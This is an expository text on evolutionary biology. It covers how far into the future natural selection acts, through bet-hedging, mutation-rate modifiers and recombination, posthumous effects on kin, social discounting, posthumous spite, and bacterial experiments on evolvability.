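Full germination gives the highest arithmetic mean fitness, but the first drought wipes out every line whose seeds all germinate. Geometric mean fitness is highest when about 76 percent of seeds germinate. Each plant lives for less than a year, but the drought that determines whether a variant persists may come many generations after that variant first appeared.

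No plant population can double every year for long, so Smith and colleagues include crowding by reducing each plant's seed production as the number of seedlings rises. They then ask whether a rare new variant would increase in a population that has already filled its habitat. In an unchanging climate, the variant that germinates more always invades, because dormant seeds only risk dying in the soil. Dormancy becomes an advantage when, in some years, the seeds that germinate leave no offspring.

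A strategy that is better in the long run cannot help a type that dies out first. Suppose that dormancy reduces a variant's growth by 10 percent relative to the ordinary type in every normal year, and that a severe drought kills all plants without dormant seeds. The habitat holds 10,000 plants, half of each type. After 20 normal years the variant is down to about 1,080 plants, but if a drought comes then, only the variant survives, and it takes over the habitat. After 100 normal years its expected number is 0.27, so it has probably died out, in which case the next drought destroys the whole population.

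The limit in this example depends on the size of the population and how large a disadvantage dormancy carries. The variant's expected number falls below one after about 87 years in a population of 10,000 and about 131 years in a population of a million, so a hundredfold larger population extends the limit by only half. Reducing the disadvantage from 10 percent to 1 percent extends the limit in the smaller population to roughly 900 years. New mutations could also bring the variant back. In an infinitely large population some carriers would always remain, and dormancy would prevail no matter how rare the droughts were. *The evolution of bet-hedging adaptations to rare scenarios* likewise argues that an infinite population should evolve the strategy with the highest geometric mean fitness, but that in a finite one selection may be too weak to adapt organisms to conditions they seldom meet.

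The long-run growth rate also does not account for accidental extinction, the fate of most new variants. Okabe and colleagues simulated its effect in populations that started with 100 individuals. In one model, parents divided their offspring between a risky habitat and a steady one. Offspring in the risky habitat multiplied by 1.2 in two years out of three and by 0.7 in the other, while those in the steady habitat multiplied by 0.98 every year. The arithmetic mean of the yearly growth factor was highest when parents put all their offspring in the risky habitat, and the geometric mean was highest when they put about 85 percent there. Populations were also most likely to survive when parents used both habitats, but the best split depended on how many generations the researchers counted. Populations with the same geometric mean of 0.95 still differed in how often they survived for 100 generations.

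The geometric mean therefore predicts well which type wins if both persist, but is less reliable for predicting which type persists. This does not mean that selection's objective is limited to one lifetime, since the accidents that eliminate a variant can happen in any generation.

### Survival of the flattest

High mutation rates can also favor a type that reproduces more slowly. Biologists often picture possible genotypes (versions of an organism's whole set of genes) as a landscape, in which similar genotypes lie close together and height represents fitness. A small mutation usually causes a large drop in fitness on a narrow peak, but most mutants on a broad peak do about as well as their parents. When mutation is frequent, a group of genotypes on a lower but broader peak can therefore outcompete one on a higher, narrower peak. Caltech researchers called this "survival of the flattest".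 Their paper, *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* (2001), tested the earlier theoretical prediction that selection favors the cloud of genotypes, connected by mutation, with the highest average replication rate.

Bull, Meyers and Lachmann (2005), in *Quasispecies Made Simple*, reduce the theory to two types. Each has a fitness w, which is its number of offspring, and loses a fraction μ of those offspring to mutation. What matters is how many offspring remain of the parent's own type:

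replacement rate = w × (1 − μ)

In one of their examples, the taller type has 3 offspring and the broader type has 2, but mutation removes twice as large a fraction of the taller type's offspring. If the losses are 20 percent and 10 percent, the taller type has 2.4 offspring left and the broader type has 1.8, so the taller type wins. At 50 percent and 25 percent, they tie at 1.5. At 60 percent and 30 percent, the broader type wins with 1.4 left to the taller type's 1.2, even though it had fewer offspring before the losses.

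A peak is broad when many genotypes produce the same working organism. Bull and colleagues found that adding genotypes to such a set raises its replacement rate, provided mutations can lead back toward the middle of the set as well as toward its edge. A line of descent near the middle can go through several harmless mutations before one does damage. A genotype's position in the set can therefore affect descendants several generations away, even if it does not affect the organism's own survival.

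Harris gives a formula for smooth peaks. For a landscape with two dimensions it is

λ = f_max × 2 / (2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν))

Here f_max is the height of the peak, and ν is the square of the typical size of a mutation divided by the square of the peak's width. A peak of height 3 with ν = 0.5 has a long-run growth factor of 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. A peak of height 2 that is about three times as wide has ν = 0.05, which gives 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, so selection favors the lower peak. With no mutation, ν is zero, the fraction equals 1, and height alone determines the outcome. *Mathematical description of continuous time and space replicator-mutator equations* (2024) reaches the same conclusion about height in a related model and adds that a population can go extinct on a very high peak if the slopes are steep enough and mutation is frequent enough.

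Tejero, Marín and Montero (2011), in *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest*, argue that selection still operates normally in these cases and has not been overpowered by mutation. They define effective fitness as the replication rate multiplied by the chance of copying the type correctly. In one example, a fast type replicates five times as quickly as its mutants, but an exact copy requires all 20 units of its sequence to be correct. Once the accuracy per unit falls below about 92 percent, the mutants have the higher effective fitness and selection favors them, because the fast type's miscopied offspring don't help it to spread.

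High mutation rates do not always favor broad fitness peaks over narrow ones. *Robustness and epistasis in mutation-selection models* (2009) examines a high, narrow plateau and a low, broad one at opposite ends of a space of possible sequences. It finds that beyond a critical sequence length, the population never settles on the broad plateau. When mutation becomes too frequent for the population to stay on the narrow plateau, the population scatters across the whole space.

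### Genes that act by changing other genes

In the models above, a gene and its late effects stay together because each organism passes on its whole genome. Sexual reproduction can separate them. This matters most for modifiers, which are genes that act by changing how other genes mutate, recombine or work. A mutator, for example, raises the mutation rate elsewhere in the genome. Its carrier may be healthy, but the carrier's descendants inherit extra mutations, and most mutations that have any effect are harmful. The mutator loses copies only if those mutations harm descendants that also carry the mutator.

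An organism with two sets of chromosomes shuffles them when it makes eggs or sperm. This shuffling, called recombination, can send the mutator to one descendant and the mutation it caused to another. The recombination rate, r (unrelated to the r in Hamilton's rule), is the chance per generation that two genes inherited together from one parent will separate. It is 0.5 for genes on different chromosomes and much lower for genes close together on one chromosome.

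The chance that the mutator and the mutation are still together after n rounds of recombination is (1 − r)ⁿ. Adding up these chances, starting with the generation in which the mutation first appears, gives the expected number of generations they spend together:

1 + (1 − r) + (1 − r)² + … = 1/r

The total is 2 generations for unlinked genes and 100 for genes with a recombination rate of 0.01. Asexual organisms have no recombination, so it sets no limit for them.

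These totals are averages, and some pairs of genes stay together longer. Two unlinked genes have a 25 percent chance of still being together after two generations and about a 0.1 percent chance after ten. With r = 0.01, the chance is 90 percent after ten generations and 37 percent after a hundred. Selection therefore still acts against a gene that causes a late harm, but this effect weakens with each generation of delay, at a rate set by recombination.

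Kimura (1967), in *On the evolutionary adjustment of spontaneous mutation rates*, calculated the resulting selection against a mutator by counting all of its descendant copies in every later generation. If selection removes a fraction k of the copies each generation, a single copy leaves 1/k copies in total, including itself. A smaller total therefore means stronger selection. Kimura wrote one equation for a mutator next to a healthy gene and another for a mutator next to a damaged one, and solved them together. When the extra mutations are rare, the solution is approximately

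k ≈ s × Δμ / (s + r(1 − s))

Here Δμ is the increase in the mutation rate of the other gene, and s is the fraction by which one copy of the resulting mutation reduces fitness. For unlinked genes and mild mutations, the formula gives about 2sΔμ, which is the harm sΔμ multiplied by the two generations that the mutator and the mutation stay together on average. A mutator's effect on any one gene is tiny, but the effects add up across genes. In Kimura's example, a mutator raises the mutation rate of 10,000 genes by 1 in 100,000 each, and every mutation reduces fitness by 5 percent. The mutator then loses about 1 percent of its copies per generation, even though it does no direct harm to its carriers.

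### What the estimate of 1/r leaves out

Either recombination or selection can end the association. Selection ends it when the mutation kills a descendant or prevents it from breeding. Kimura's solution includes both causes, while the simple sum includes only recombination. His solution implies that the association lasts 1/(s + r(1 − s)) generations on average.

| Recombination rate | Recombination alone | Each mutation costs 0.05% | Each mutation costs 5% |
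|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (unlinked) | 2 generations | 2 | 1.9 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 95 | 17 |
| 0 (asexual) | no limit | 2,000 | 20 |

The estimate of 1/r works well when the harm is much smaller than the recombination rate. With closely linked genes and a harm of 5 percent, it greatly overestimates how long the association lasts. Selection still acts against the mutator when the association is shorter. In an asexual organism, a mutation that reduces fitness by 5 percent lasts for an average of 20 generations, and 20 × 5 percent is 1, so each such mutation eventually eliminates the equivalent of one copy of the mutator. A mutation that reduces fitness by 0.05 percent takes 2,000 generations to have the same total effect.

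The order of events within a generation also matters. *Modifiers of mutation-selection balance* (Kondrashov 1995) models a life cycle in which recombination comes between a new mutation and the first round of selection against it. Recombination then separates half of the new mutations from an unlinked mutator before they do any harm. The expected harm to the mutator is one generation's worth per mutation instead of two.

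Kimura also assumed a very large population that mates at random, and mutations so rare that no individual inherits two copies of the same one. Later work relaxed some of these assumptions without removing the basic effect. According to *An Evolutionary Reduction Principle for Mutation Rates at Multiple Loci* (2009), recombination mixes a modifier's carriers back into the general population, which should weaken selection on the modifier but not reverse its direction. *Evolution under Stochastic Transmission* (2025) allows a new modifier's mutation rate to vary randomly between generations. Whether the modifier can spread then depends on the pattern of this variation, the strength of selection and the recombination rate, as well as the average mutation rate.

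Biologists still use the figure of two generations. *Evolution of the Insertion-Deletion Mutation Rate Across the Tree of Life* estimates selection on a modifier by multiplying the average harm per mutation, the change in the number of mutations, and the number of generations the mutations stay with the modifier. It sets that number of generations at about two for sexual species.

Saeidi, Sella and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of mutators of arbitrary dominance in humans*, apply the same estimate to seven known human mutators. They assume that 8 percent of the genome is under strong selection and that a harmful mutation there reduces fitness by 0.05 percent. If a mutator makes parents with two copies pass on three extra mutations, selection against it is about 0.024 percent per generation. In the ancestral human population, with an effective size of about 20,000, selection that weak would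 still be roughly ten times as powerful as drift.

The frequencies of six of the seven mutators fit the model. The exception, a variant of the gene *MUTYH*, is more common than the model predicts, and Saeidi and colleagues do not know why. The six matches support the model only moderately, because a wide range of assumptions would fit them equally well and the two-generation figure is an input to the model. The model also leaves out any direct harm that a mutator does to its carriers, such as cancer. Even so, the results are what one would expect if selection acts on these genes through mutations that carriers pass to later generations.

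Recombination separates modifiers from their benefits in the same way. A mutator occasionally produces a useful mutation, and in an asexual population the two can then spread together. *Mutator dynamics in sexual and asexual experimental populations of yeast* cites many experimental studies of this hitchhiking and explains that recombination should prevent it in sexual populations. In simulations of a sexual species in a changing climate, *Elevated mutation rates are unlikely to evolve in sexual species* found that mutation rates became relatively high only if the modifier and the genes it affected never separated, or if half of all mutations were beneficial, which is far from realistic.

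Kimura accepted that a species with too few mutations might eventually fail to adapt and go extinct. He had little doubt that selection lowers mutation rates, but was much less certain that it keeps them from falling too low. The harm from extra mutations starts within a generation or two, while the mutator is still likely to be present, but the benefit of being able to adapt may come thousands of generations later, when an unlinked mutator has long been separated from the mutations it caused.

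If a generation lasts 25 years, two generations of association last 50 years, about the span that one participant in the AI debates assigned to inclusive fitness as a whole. With a recombination rate of 0.01, the association lasts up to 2,500 years. Neither figure applies to a gene whose late effects occur only in descendants that carry it, like the variant that harms great-grandchildren, because recombination cannot separate a gene from itself. The selection horizon for such a gene depends on whether the gene and its competitors both last until the effect occurs. In all of these models, an organism stops reproducing when it dies, but its effects on descendants still count after its death.

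## Models of effects that outlive the organism and fall on its kin

A gene that harms great-grandchildren from within, like the hypothetical variant above, affects only descendants that inherit it. An animal can also affect later generations by changing their environment, such as by digging a burrow, storing food or poisoning the soil. The benefit or harm then falls on whoever lives there after its death, whether or not they carry the gene behind the behavior. Selection responds to this effect only if carriers of the gene receive more or less of it than everyone else, so the outcome depends largely on where the dead animal's kin live.

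### Counting gene copies by generation

In a sexual species, a parent passes a given gene copy to each child with probability one half. If the population is large and mates are unrelated, an animal's relatedness to a descendant n generations later is therefore (1/2)ⁿ. The number of descendants usually grows as fast as relatedness shrinks, so distant descendants are not negligible as a group. In a population of constant size, each animal has two offspring on average, each shared with a mate, and so four grandchildren and about 2ⁿ descendants in generation n.

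| Generation | Expected descendants | Relatedness to each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (children) | 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 2 (grandchildren) | 4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| 3 (great-grandchildren) | 8 | 1/8 | 1 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1/1,024 | 1 |

The total is also the expected number of copies of one particular gene copy, and it stays at 1 in every generation.

Suppose an act reduces an animal's offspring by 0.1 and lets each of its eight great-grandchildren have 0.2 more offspring. Each great-grandchild has a relatedness of 1/8 to the animal, so the benefit in Hamilton's rule is 8 × 1/8 × 0.2 = 0.2. This exceeds the cost of 0.1, so selection favors the act even if the animal dies long before the great-grandchildren are born. If each of its 1,024 descendants in the tenth generation had 0.2 more offspring instead, the benefit would still be 0.2, because each has a relatedness of 1/1,024.

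Few acts benefit every descendant, however. If only one great-grandchild inherits a burrow, the benefit is 1/8 × 0.2 = 0.025, which is too small for selection to favor digging it. Selection would favor digging only if the burrow gave that heir more than 0.8 extra offspring, or more than 102 if the single heir were in the tenth generation. Delay therefore greatly weakens selection for acts that benefit one heir, but hardly affects selection for acts that benefit all descendants.

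### Where lines of descent merge

The number of descendants cannot keep doubling. In a population of a million, it would exceed the whole population by the twentieth generation, so many individuals must descend from the same ancestor by several routes. Joseph Chang (1999) calculated how quickly ancestry spreads in a population of constant size N in which each person's two parents are drawn at random from the previous generation. After about 1.77 × log₂N generations, each member of the original population is an ancestor either of everyone alive or of nobody. For a million individuals this takes about 35 generations, or roughly 900 years if a generation lasts 25 years. A population a thousand times larger needs only about 18 more generations.

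An ancestor of everyone may have contributed more to some people than to others, but these differences also shrink quickly. A child's expected share of an ancestor's genes is the average of its parents' shares, so under random mating the variance in expected shares halves every generation. In a population of a million, the typical individual in the 35th generation has an expected share within about half a percent of the population average.

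Relatedness is measured relative to the population average, so it is close to zero once everyone is about equally likely to carry the ancestor's gene, even though everyone is a descendant. A well that gives everyone 10 percent more offspring therefore has no effect on gene frequencies.

Such a benefit may still influence later evolution, because lasting changes to an environment can alter selection on later generations regardless of how closely they are related to the organisms that made the changes (Fogarty and Wade, 2022, *Niche construction in quantitative traits*). Earthworms' changes to soil, for example, last for generations and may favor worms with different skins. But if all worms share the altered soil equally, a gene for burrowing gains no advantage over its competitors from the change. A gene's effects can therefore shape evolution after they stop helping or hurting the gene itself.

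Nick Barton and Alison Etheridge (2011) asked how soon an individual's long-term genetic contribution is settled. They used reproductive value, which here means the expected number of copies of each of an individual's genes in distant generations, given its family tree. In their simplest model, an individual's reproductive value settles within about ten generations, whatever the size of the population. By then its line has either died out or spread through so many descendants that their good and bad luck averages out. Lehtonen and Otsuka (2023), in *Evolutionary game theory of continuous traits from a causal perspective*, explain that biologists also use reproductive values as weights, so that a calculation of change over one generation accounts for long-term contributions.

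Selection is not limited to ten generations, though. That model has no late effects because its individuals leave nothing behind that could help or harm their later descendants in particular. If an ancestor's burrow collapsed on its descendants in the twelfth generation, the ancestor's genetic contribution would fall after it had apparently settled.

### Relatives who stay in the same place

In a well-mixed population, the next occupant of a burrow is a random stranger, so the burrow's effect on later occupants has no weight in selection even one generation after the digger's death, long before lines of descent merge. If young animals tend to settle near their birthplace, the next occupant is more likely than a random member of the population to be the digger's descendant.

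Lehmann (2007), in *The evolution of trans-generational altruism*, worked out what this does to selection. In his model, a very large number of patches each hold N adults. Every individual inherits its genes from one parent. Adults reproduce and die, each of their young moves to a random other patch with probability m, and the young then compete until N remain in each patch. A mutation makes its carriers give up some of their own reproduction, C, to increase the reproduction of everyone in their patch. The total benefit to the patch is B₀ in the carrier's own generation and Bₜ in the generation t steps later. Helping spreads if

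Σ Bₜ × (1 − m)ᵗ / N > C

The term (1 − m)ᵗ is the chance that a line of descent has stayed in the patch for t generations, and 1/N is the chance that the line began with the helper and not with one of its neighbors.

For a benefit in the helper's own generation, the weight is 1/N, only the helper's share of what it gave to the group. Neighbors are relatives too, but helping them adds nothing because their extra young compete with the helper's own young for the same few places. Peter Taylor showed in 1992 that the benefit to relatives and the added competition cancel exactly in a simple model of this kind. A posthumous benefit avoids part of this problem because its recipients do not compete with the helper.

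Suppose a communal nest has ten occupants, building it reduces the builder's number of young by 10 percent, and 10 percent of the young migrate. If the nest falls apart within a generation, selection favors building only once the group gains as many extra young as one individual normally produces. If each generation instead inherits a nest 90 percent as useful as the previous generation's, the first generation needs to gain only 19 percent of that number. The builder's own share of that gain is 1.9 percent, less than the 10 percent it lost. The other 8.1 percent, or 81 percent of the total return, comes from generations after its death.

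A lower migration rate keeps descendants in place for longer. The weight of a benefit falls by half in about seven generations with 10 percent migration, and in about 69 with 1 percent. But low migration also makes neighbors more alike genetically, which leaves less variation for selection to act on. In patches of ten, relatedness between neighbors is about 0.30 with 10 percent migration and 0.83 with 1 percent. The overall strength of selection is proportional to one minus relatedness, so it is about four times weaker with 1 percent migration. If patches exchange no migrants, the posthumous effects cancel out completely, because everyone who benefits from a nest competes only with others who benefit from the same nest.

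Lehmann found that relatedness between the helper and its patch falls by the factor 1 − m each generation, even when every individual has two parents, provided both sexes migrate equally often. Relatedness to a single descendant halves each generation, but the number of descendants in the patch grows, which is the same balance as in the count of great-grandchildren.

Lehmann, Alger and Weibull (2015), in *Does evolution lead to maximizing behavior?*, use a similar population to define a mutant's success over many generations. They follow its line of descent in one patch from the founder until the line dies out, which is certain to happen in finite time, and average the number of surviving offspring over every member of the line. The count includes offspring that settle elsewhere and start new local lines. This average determines whether the mutant can invade, and it has no fixed cut-off at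 one lifetime or any other number of generations.

### How far the effects count in time and space

Migrants in these models go to a random patch and practically never return. Real animals and seeds usually travel short distances, so their descendants may come back. In *The adaptive dynamics of niche constructing traits in spatially subdivided populations*, Lehmann extends his earlier model to patches arranged in a line or on a grid, and lets an act affect other patches as well as the actor's own. A posthumous effect on any patch is weighted by the chance that an individual living there inherited the gene from the actor. Only direct descent counts, because competition among kin cancels out any similarity through siblings or cousins.

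A line of descent then follows a random walk, with one step per generation. The table shows the chance that it is in its original patch after a given time, assuming that 10 percent of the young migrate and that there are enough patches for the edges of the habitat not to matter.

| Generations | Migrants go to a random patch | Migrants go next door, patches on a grid | Migrants go next door, patches in a line |
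|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 10 | 35% | 40% | 45% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 3% | 13% |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 0.3% | 4% |

After ten generations, the pattern of migration makes little difference. After 100, a benefit to the original patch counts more than 4,000 times as much if patches lie in a line and migrants move to adjacent patches as it does if migrants scatter at random. Each figure must still be divided by the patch size, N, so even the 13 percent becomes 1.3 percent in patches of ten.

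These chances decline so slowly that their sum has no upper limit on an endless line or grid. If an improvement to a patch lasted forever, its benefits would eventually outweigh any loss of fitness to the individual that made it. But no habitat is endless, and nothing an animal builds lasts forever. According to Lehmann, individuals far enough apart in time are unrelated whatever the structure of the population. In practice, how far into the future selection acts depends on how long the nest, the store or the damage lasts, and on how long descendants remain concentrated around it. Beavers can inherit dams that are hundreds of years old, or many beaver generations.

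Lehmann applied the model to animals that consume a renewable resource. An individual that eats less has fewer young but leaves more for later residents of the same place. Selection can favor such restraint only if consumption also slows the resource's replenishment, so that a unit left uneaten leads to more than one unit later. Even then, restraint evolves less readily if the young disperse widely, if animals feed over a large area, or if the resource disappears quickly on its own. When consumption does not affect replenishment, or when the population is fully mixed, selection in the model favors ever heavier use until the resource is gone.

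The last result agrees with a more general one. In a well-mixed population, a variant that leaves more offspring in the next generation can spread to everyone even if its damage to the environment eventually drives the population extinct. Biologists call this evolutionary suicide. The variant with harmful great-grandchildren loses ground because the harm falls on its own carriers, but a variant that ruins the environment for everyone has no such disadvantage, however soon the damage comes.

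### Selection on survival in late life

W. D. Hamilton, who formulated the rule for helping relatives, also showed that selection can lose its force within a lifetime. In 1966 he calculated how strongly selection opposes a gene that causes death at a particular age. In a population of constant size, the strength of selection depends on how many offspring an organism can still expect after that age.

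Suppose an animal can have one offspring at each of the ages 2, 4, 6 and 8, and its chances of surviving to those ages are 80, 60, 40 and 20 percent. At birth, its expected number of offspring is 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 2. A gene that kills its carriers just before age 2 eliminates all of these expected offspring. One that kills just before age 6 reduces the total by 0.6, or 30 percent, and one that kills just before age 8 reduces it by 10 percent. After the last birth, death no longer reduces the animal's number of offspring, so direct selection on its survival falls to zero. In a growing population, later births count for even less because offspring born earlier start reproducing sooner.

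Help for kin changes this result. If a nine-year-old animal helps each of two surviving offspring raise 0.1 more young, its survival is worth 2 × 1/2 × 0.1 = 0.1 offspring of its own. Selection then still favors its survival, even though it will never breed again.

Hamilton's result concerns the age at which a gene affects its carrier's survival, not the delay between an act and its consequences, so it does not support the premise that selection is limited to a lifetime or less. An animal might dig a burrow at age 2 that shelters its great-grandchildren when it would have been 15. Selection no longer acts on the animal's own survival at that age, but this does not reduce the burrow's value.

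### Discounting benefits to oneself and to the community

Sozou (2009), in *Individual and social discounting in a viscous population*, compares the discount rates that natural selection would produce for delayed benefits to the organism itself and to its patch. A viscous population is one in which the young tend not to move far. A discount rate is the rate at which a benefit's value, here its effect on inclusive fitness, falls the longer the benefit is delayed.

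His model again has a very large number of patches with N members each, but individuals can live through many rounds of reproduction. A newborn replaces a random member of its own patch, or of another patch if it disperses. Occasionally, an entire patch is destroyed and a copy of another patch takes its place.

An organism can use a delayed benefit to itself only if it is still alive and its patch still exists. The individual discount rate is therefore the death rate plus the rate at which patches are destroyed. A delayed benefit to the patch doesn't require the organism to survive. This benefit loses value when the patch is destroyed or when an immigrant replaces a member who died. If a locally born newcomer replaces the member instead, expected relatedness stays the same. The social discount rate is therefore the rate of patch destruction plus the product of the death rate and the proportion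 of young that disperse.

Suppose 2 percent of individuals die each year, one newborn in ten disperses, and 0.1 percent of patches are destroyed each year. The individual rate is then 2 + 0.1 = 2.1 percent, and the social rate is 0.1 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.3 percent.

| Delay | Value of a benefit to oneself | Value of a benefit to the patch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 50 years | 35% | 86% |
| 100 years | 12% | 74% |
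| 500 years | 0.003% | 22% |

Average life expectancy in this example is under 50 years, but a benefit to the patch keeps more than a fifth of its value after 500 years.

Each column starts from its own 100 percent, so a low discount rate does not mean that the organism should give up much for its community. A benefit to the whole patch starts out worth only 1/N as much as the same benefit to the organism alone. In a patch of 50, selection would favor giving up 0.1 offspring for an immediate gain only if the patch as a whole gained more than 5, of which the organism itself would get 0.1. If the gain came 100 years later, the required gain would be only about a third larger, at about 6.8. The value of an immediate gain comes entirely from the organism's own share, but after 100 years more than four fifths of the value comes through descendants.

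Sozou also considers collective decisions, in which everyone in the patch has to contribute. Selection then favors a larger investment in the future, but the social discount rate stays the same.

Lehmann and Rousset (2011), in *The evolution of social discounting in hierarchically clustered populations*, confirm Sozou's rate for the case where migrants choose a patch at random, and then drop that assumption. In their model, families form villages, villages form clans, and so on, and migrants usually go to a group close to their own in this hierarchy. The discount rate is then no longer constant and typically starts high and falls as the delay gets longer, a pattern economists call hyperbolic discounting. It falls because some descendants leave the family group early, but many remain in the village, and their own descendants may return. The value of a benefit still approaches zero in the very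 long run.

Distance in the hierarchy reduces the value much more sharply than time does. In one example, a population of 10 million has six levels of grouping and a migration rate of 10 percent. Selection there favors helping members of one's own group and village, but it has almost no effect on behavior toward anyone beyond the village.

Robson and Szentes reach a similar conclusion in *A biological theory of social discounting* (2014), using an economic model. In this model, private saving evolves through selection among individuals and public saving through selection among groups. At equilibrium, private capital must earn a return at least 2–3 percent higher than public capital, which means people value the distant future more highly when they decide together. This result depends on groups competing as units, which Sozou's model includes only through the replacement of whole patches.

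*Research suggests we may be genetically programmed to care*, a University of Warwick announcement of Sozou's study, reports his suggestion that people may have an innate tendency to care about their communities over periods much longer than a lifespan. The model shows how such a tendency could have evolved, but not that it did. It assumes that organisms repeatedly faced choices between present and future benefits, that heritable differences affected their choices, and that dispersal and death rates stayed constant. It also gives no reason to expect concern for distant strangers, to whom relatedness is zero or slightly negative.

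### Posthumous spite

Relatedness can be negative because it is measured against the population average. If an animal's descendants are more common than average near its old home, they must be less common than average somewhere else. Selection can therefore favor an act that harms the inhabitants of those other places after the actor's death, even if the actor has fewer young as a result. Biologists call this posthumous spite. When the victims have fewer young, more places are left for others, who are more likely to carry the actor's gene.

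*The evolution of environmentally mediated social interactions and posthumous spite* (Mullon, Peña and Lehmann, 2024) models organisms that lower their own fitness by releasing a substance into their surroundings. The substance may be a resource that helps whoever encounters it or a poison that harms them. It drifts between patches, decays over time and affects only later generations, since all adults die after reproducing. Organisms don't choose whom to help or harm, and a single heritable trait determines which kind of substance they release and how much.

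The result depends on whether the substance and the organism's descendants end up in the same places. In a population with D patches of N individuals, the weight of an effect on a patch is

(D × p − 1) / (D × N − 1)

Here p is the chance that a line of descent from the actor is in that patch when the effect arrives. The weight is positive if p is greater than 1/D, the chance in a well-mixed population, and negative if p is smaller. With 169 patches of 50 individuals, 1/D is about 0.6 percent.

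Selection favors helping when the substance an organism releases stays close to home, decays slowly, and moves about as far as the young do. It tends to favor spite when the substance and the young both move a lot, when the substance decays quickly, or when the two travel very different distances. Mullon and colleagues simulated a grid of 13 by 13 patches in which 30 percent of the young dispersed, traveling about 1.5 patches on average, while the substance always left its patch and traveled about 8. The populations evolved to release poison, in roughly the amount the theory predicted. Earlier models had suggested that spite toward random victims would rarely evolve, because organisms usually had to recognize their kin and spare them. In this simulation they didn't need to recognize kin, because the poison traveled farther than the young and so tended to miss them.

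How much an organism would sacrifice to harm others is less certain. In this grid, an effect on a patch that contains none of the actor's descendants has a weight of about −0.0001, while an effect on a patch that contains the whole line has a weight of about 0.02, some 170 times as large in magnitude. Spite can evolve despite such a small weight partly because the simulations assume that the loss to the actor rises with the fourth power of the amount of poison released. Releasing a tenth of a unit therefore causes only a ten-thousandth of the loss from releasing a whole unit. If even a small dose caused a substantial loss, selection could favor releasing none.

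Lehmann had earlier suggested bacteria as a possible example of posthumous spite, since many release toxins that suppress competing strains and may outlast the cells that made them. Some plants likewise release chemicals that stunt neighbors of the same species, including later generations. Neither case yet demonstrates posthumous spite, because a toxin may also benefit its producer by removing competitors while the producer is alive. A test would have to separate that benefit from the one after the producer's death, and measure whether the toxin spreads farther than the producer's descendants.

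## Laboratory evolution experiments that set early success against late success

In the models above, a variant can lead for many generations and still lose, provided its competitors survive until the delayed effect appears. Biologists can test this with microbes, many of which reproduce several times a day. Researchers can freeze part of a population, let the rest keep evolving, and thaw the sample years later, when they know which variants won. They can then measure how well those variants were doing before the outcome was decided.

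### Bacteria that were losing before they won

In one experiment, twelve populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* have evolved in laboratory flasks for tens of thousands of generations. For *Second-Order Selection for Evolvability in a Large Escherichia coli Population*, Woods, Barrick and colleagues (2011) thawed a sample taken from one population at generation 500. Some of the cells carried mutations, in the genes *topA* and *rbs*, that would spread to the whole population by generation 1,500. The team called these cells eventual winners and the others, whose descendants died out, eventual losers.

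They then tested two clones (groups of genetically identical cells, each grown from one cell) of each kind. All four were between 13 and 23 percent fitter than the experiment's founding bacteria, but the eventual winners were 6.3 percent less fit than the eventual losers. If that gap had stayed the same, the winners would have gone extinct in about 350 more generations.

The winners might just have been lucky to acquire a very good mutation in time. To test this, the team replayed this part of the experiment 40 times, starting ten populations from each clone. Each population evolved separately for 883 generations, about as long as the two groups had originally coexisted. The first beneficial mutation to spread gave a larger benefit in the winners' populations, but they were still about 4.5 percent behind after it spread. By the end, after several mutations on each side, they were 2.1 percent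 ahead on average. Not every descendant of a winner could beat every descendant of a loser, so luck still mattered, but the winners' descendants were more likely to prevail.

Part of the reason was *topA*, a gene that affects how tightly DNA coils and therefore how active many other genes are. The losers had their own mutation in this gene, right next to the position of the winners' mutation. The difference mattered when mutations appeared in another gene, *spoT*, which also regulates many others. One *spoT* mutation raises the fitness of the ancestral bacteria by about 9 percent. It was about as beneficial alongside the winners' version of *topA*, but had little or no benefit alongside the losers' version. In the replays, the team found *spoT* mutations in 6 of the 20 populations descended from winners and in none of the 20 descended from losers.

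The losers had therefore improved faster at first, but in a way that closed off at least one good option later. Since most of the winners' populations overtook the losers without a *spoT* mutation, Woods and colleagues think other interactions between genes also contributed. The sequenced descendants of winners and losers had acquired almost the same number of new mutations (16 and 15), so a higher mutation rate was not the cause.

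A more general pattern might also explain part of the result. Johnson, Martsul and colleagues (2019) note that in many microbes, fitter genotypes tend to be less adaptable, partly because new beneficial mutations help them less. That would let a weaker clone catch up with a stronger one, but it would not by itself explain why the weaker clone then overtook it. It also would not explain why one mutation worked with one version of *topA* and not with the other.

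The team chose its clones from a single population whose outcome was already known, so the study can't show how often later potential outweighs an early disadvantage. It does show that selection's objective isn't limited to an individual's lifetime in this case. A bacterium's life as an individual ends when it divides, but the mutations that separated winners from losers took hundreds of divisions to have their full effect.

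### Bacteria that had to keep switching

The winners prevailed because they were more evolvable, but nobody had designed the experiment to select for evolvability. Wagner (2022) wrote that biologists had little experimental evidence that selection makes organisms more evolvable. In *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025) designed a three-year experiment to test whether it can.

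The researchers used *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, a bacterium with two forms that create the conditions for each other. One makes cellulose and forms a mat on the surface of still liquid. The other makes no cellulose and thrives within the mat, but it uses up the oxygen below, which favors any mutant that can form a mat at the surface. The researchers started each tube with a single colony of one form and gave it time to produce the other by mutation, six days in one direction and three in the other. They then started the next tube with one colony of the new form.

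Each lineage was a chain of such tubes, and the team ran four groups of eight lineages. When a lineage failed to produce the required form in time, they declared it extinct and replaced it with a copy of a randomly chosen survivor. Bacteria that grew quickly but could not switch forms therefore left no descendants.

In two of the groups, the lineages that took over had lost the use of a DNA repair gene, which raised their genome-wide mutation rates about 300-fold and 350-fold. A third group died out when all its lineages failed at the 48th switch. In the fourth, which went through 80 switches, a single regulatory gene became a kind of toggle.

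The toggle depends on a sequence of seven DNA letters, GGTGCCC. When a cell copies its DNA, the strands can slip and add or remove a copy of this sequence. One extra copy garbles the rest of the gene and disables it, which turns the bacterium into a mat-former. Removing that copy repairs the gene and turns the bacterium back. Extra copies also make further slips more likely. In bacteria with six copies, the gene mutated this way more than 10,000 times as often as in the ancestor. As lineages came to rely on the toggle, the extinction rate per switch fell from 26 percent to 10 percent.

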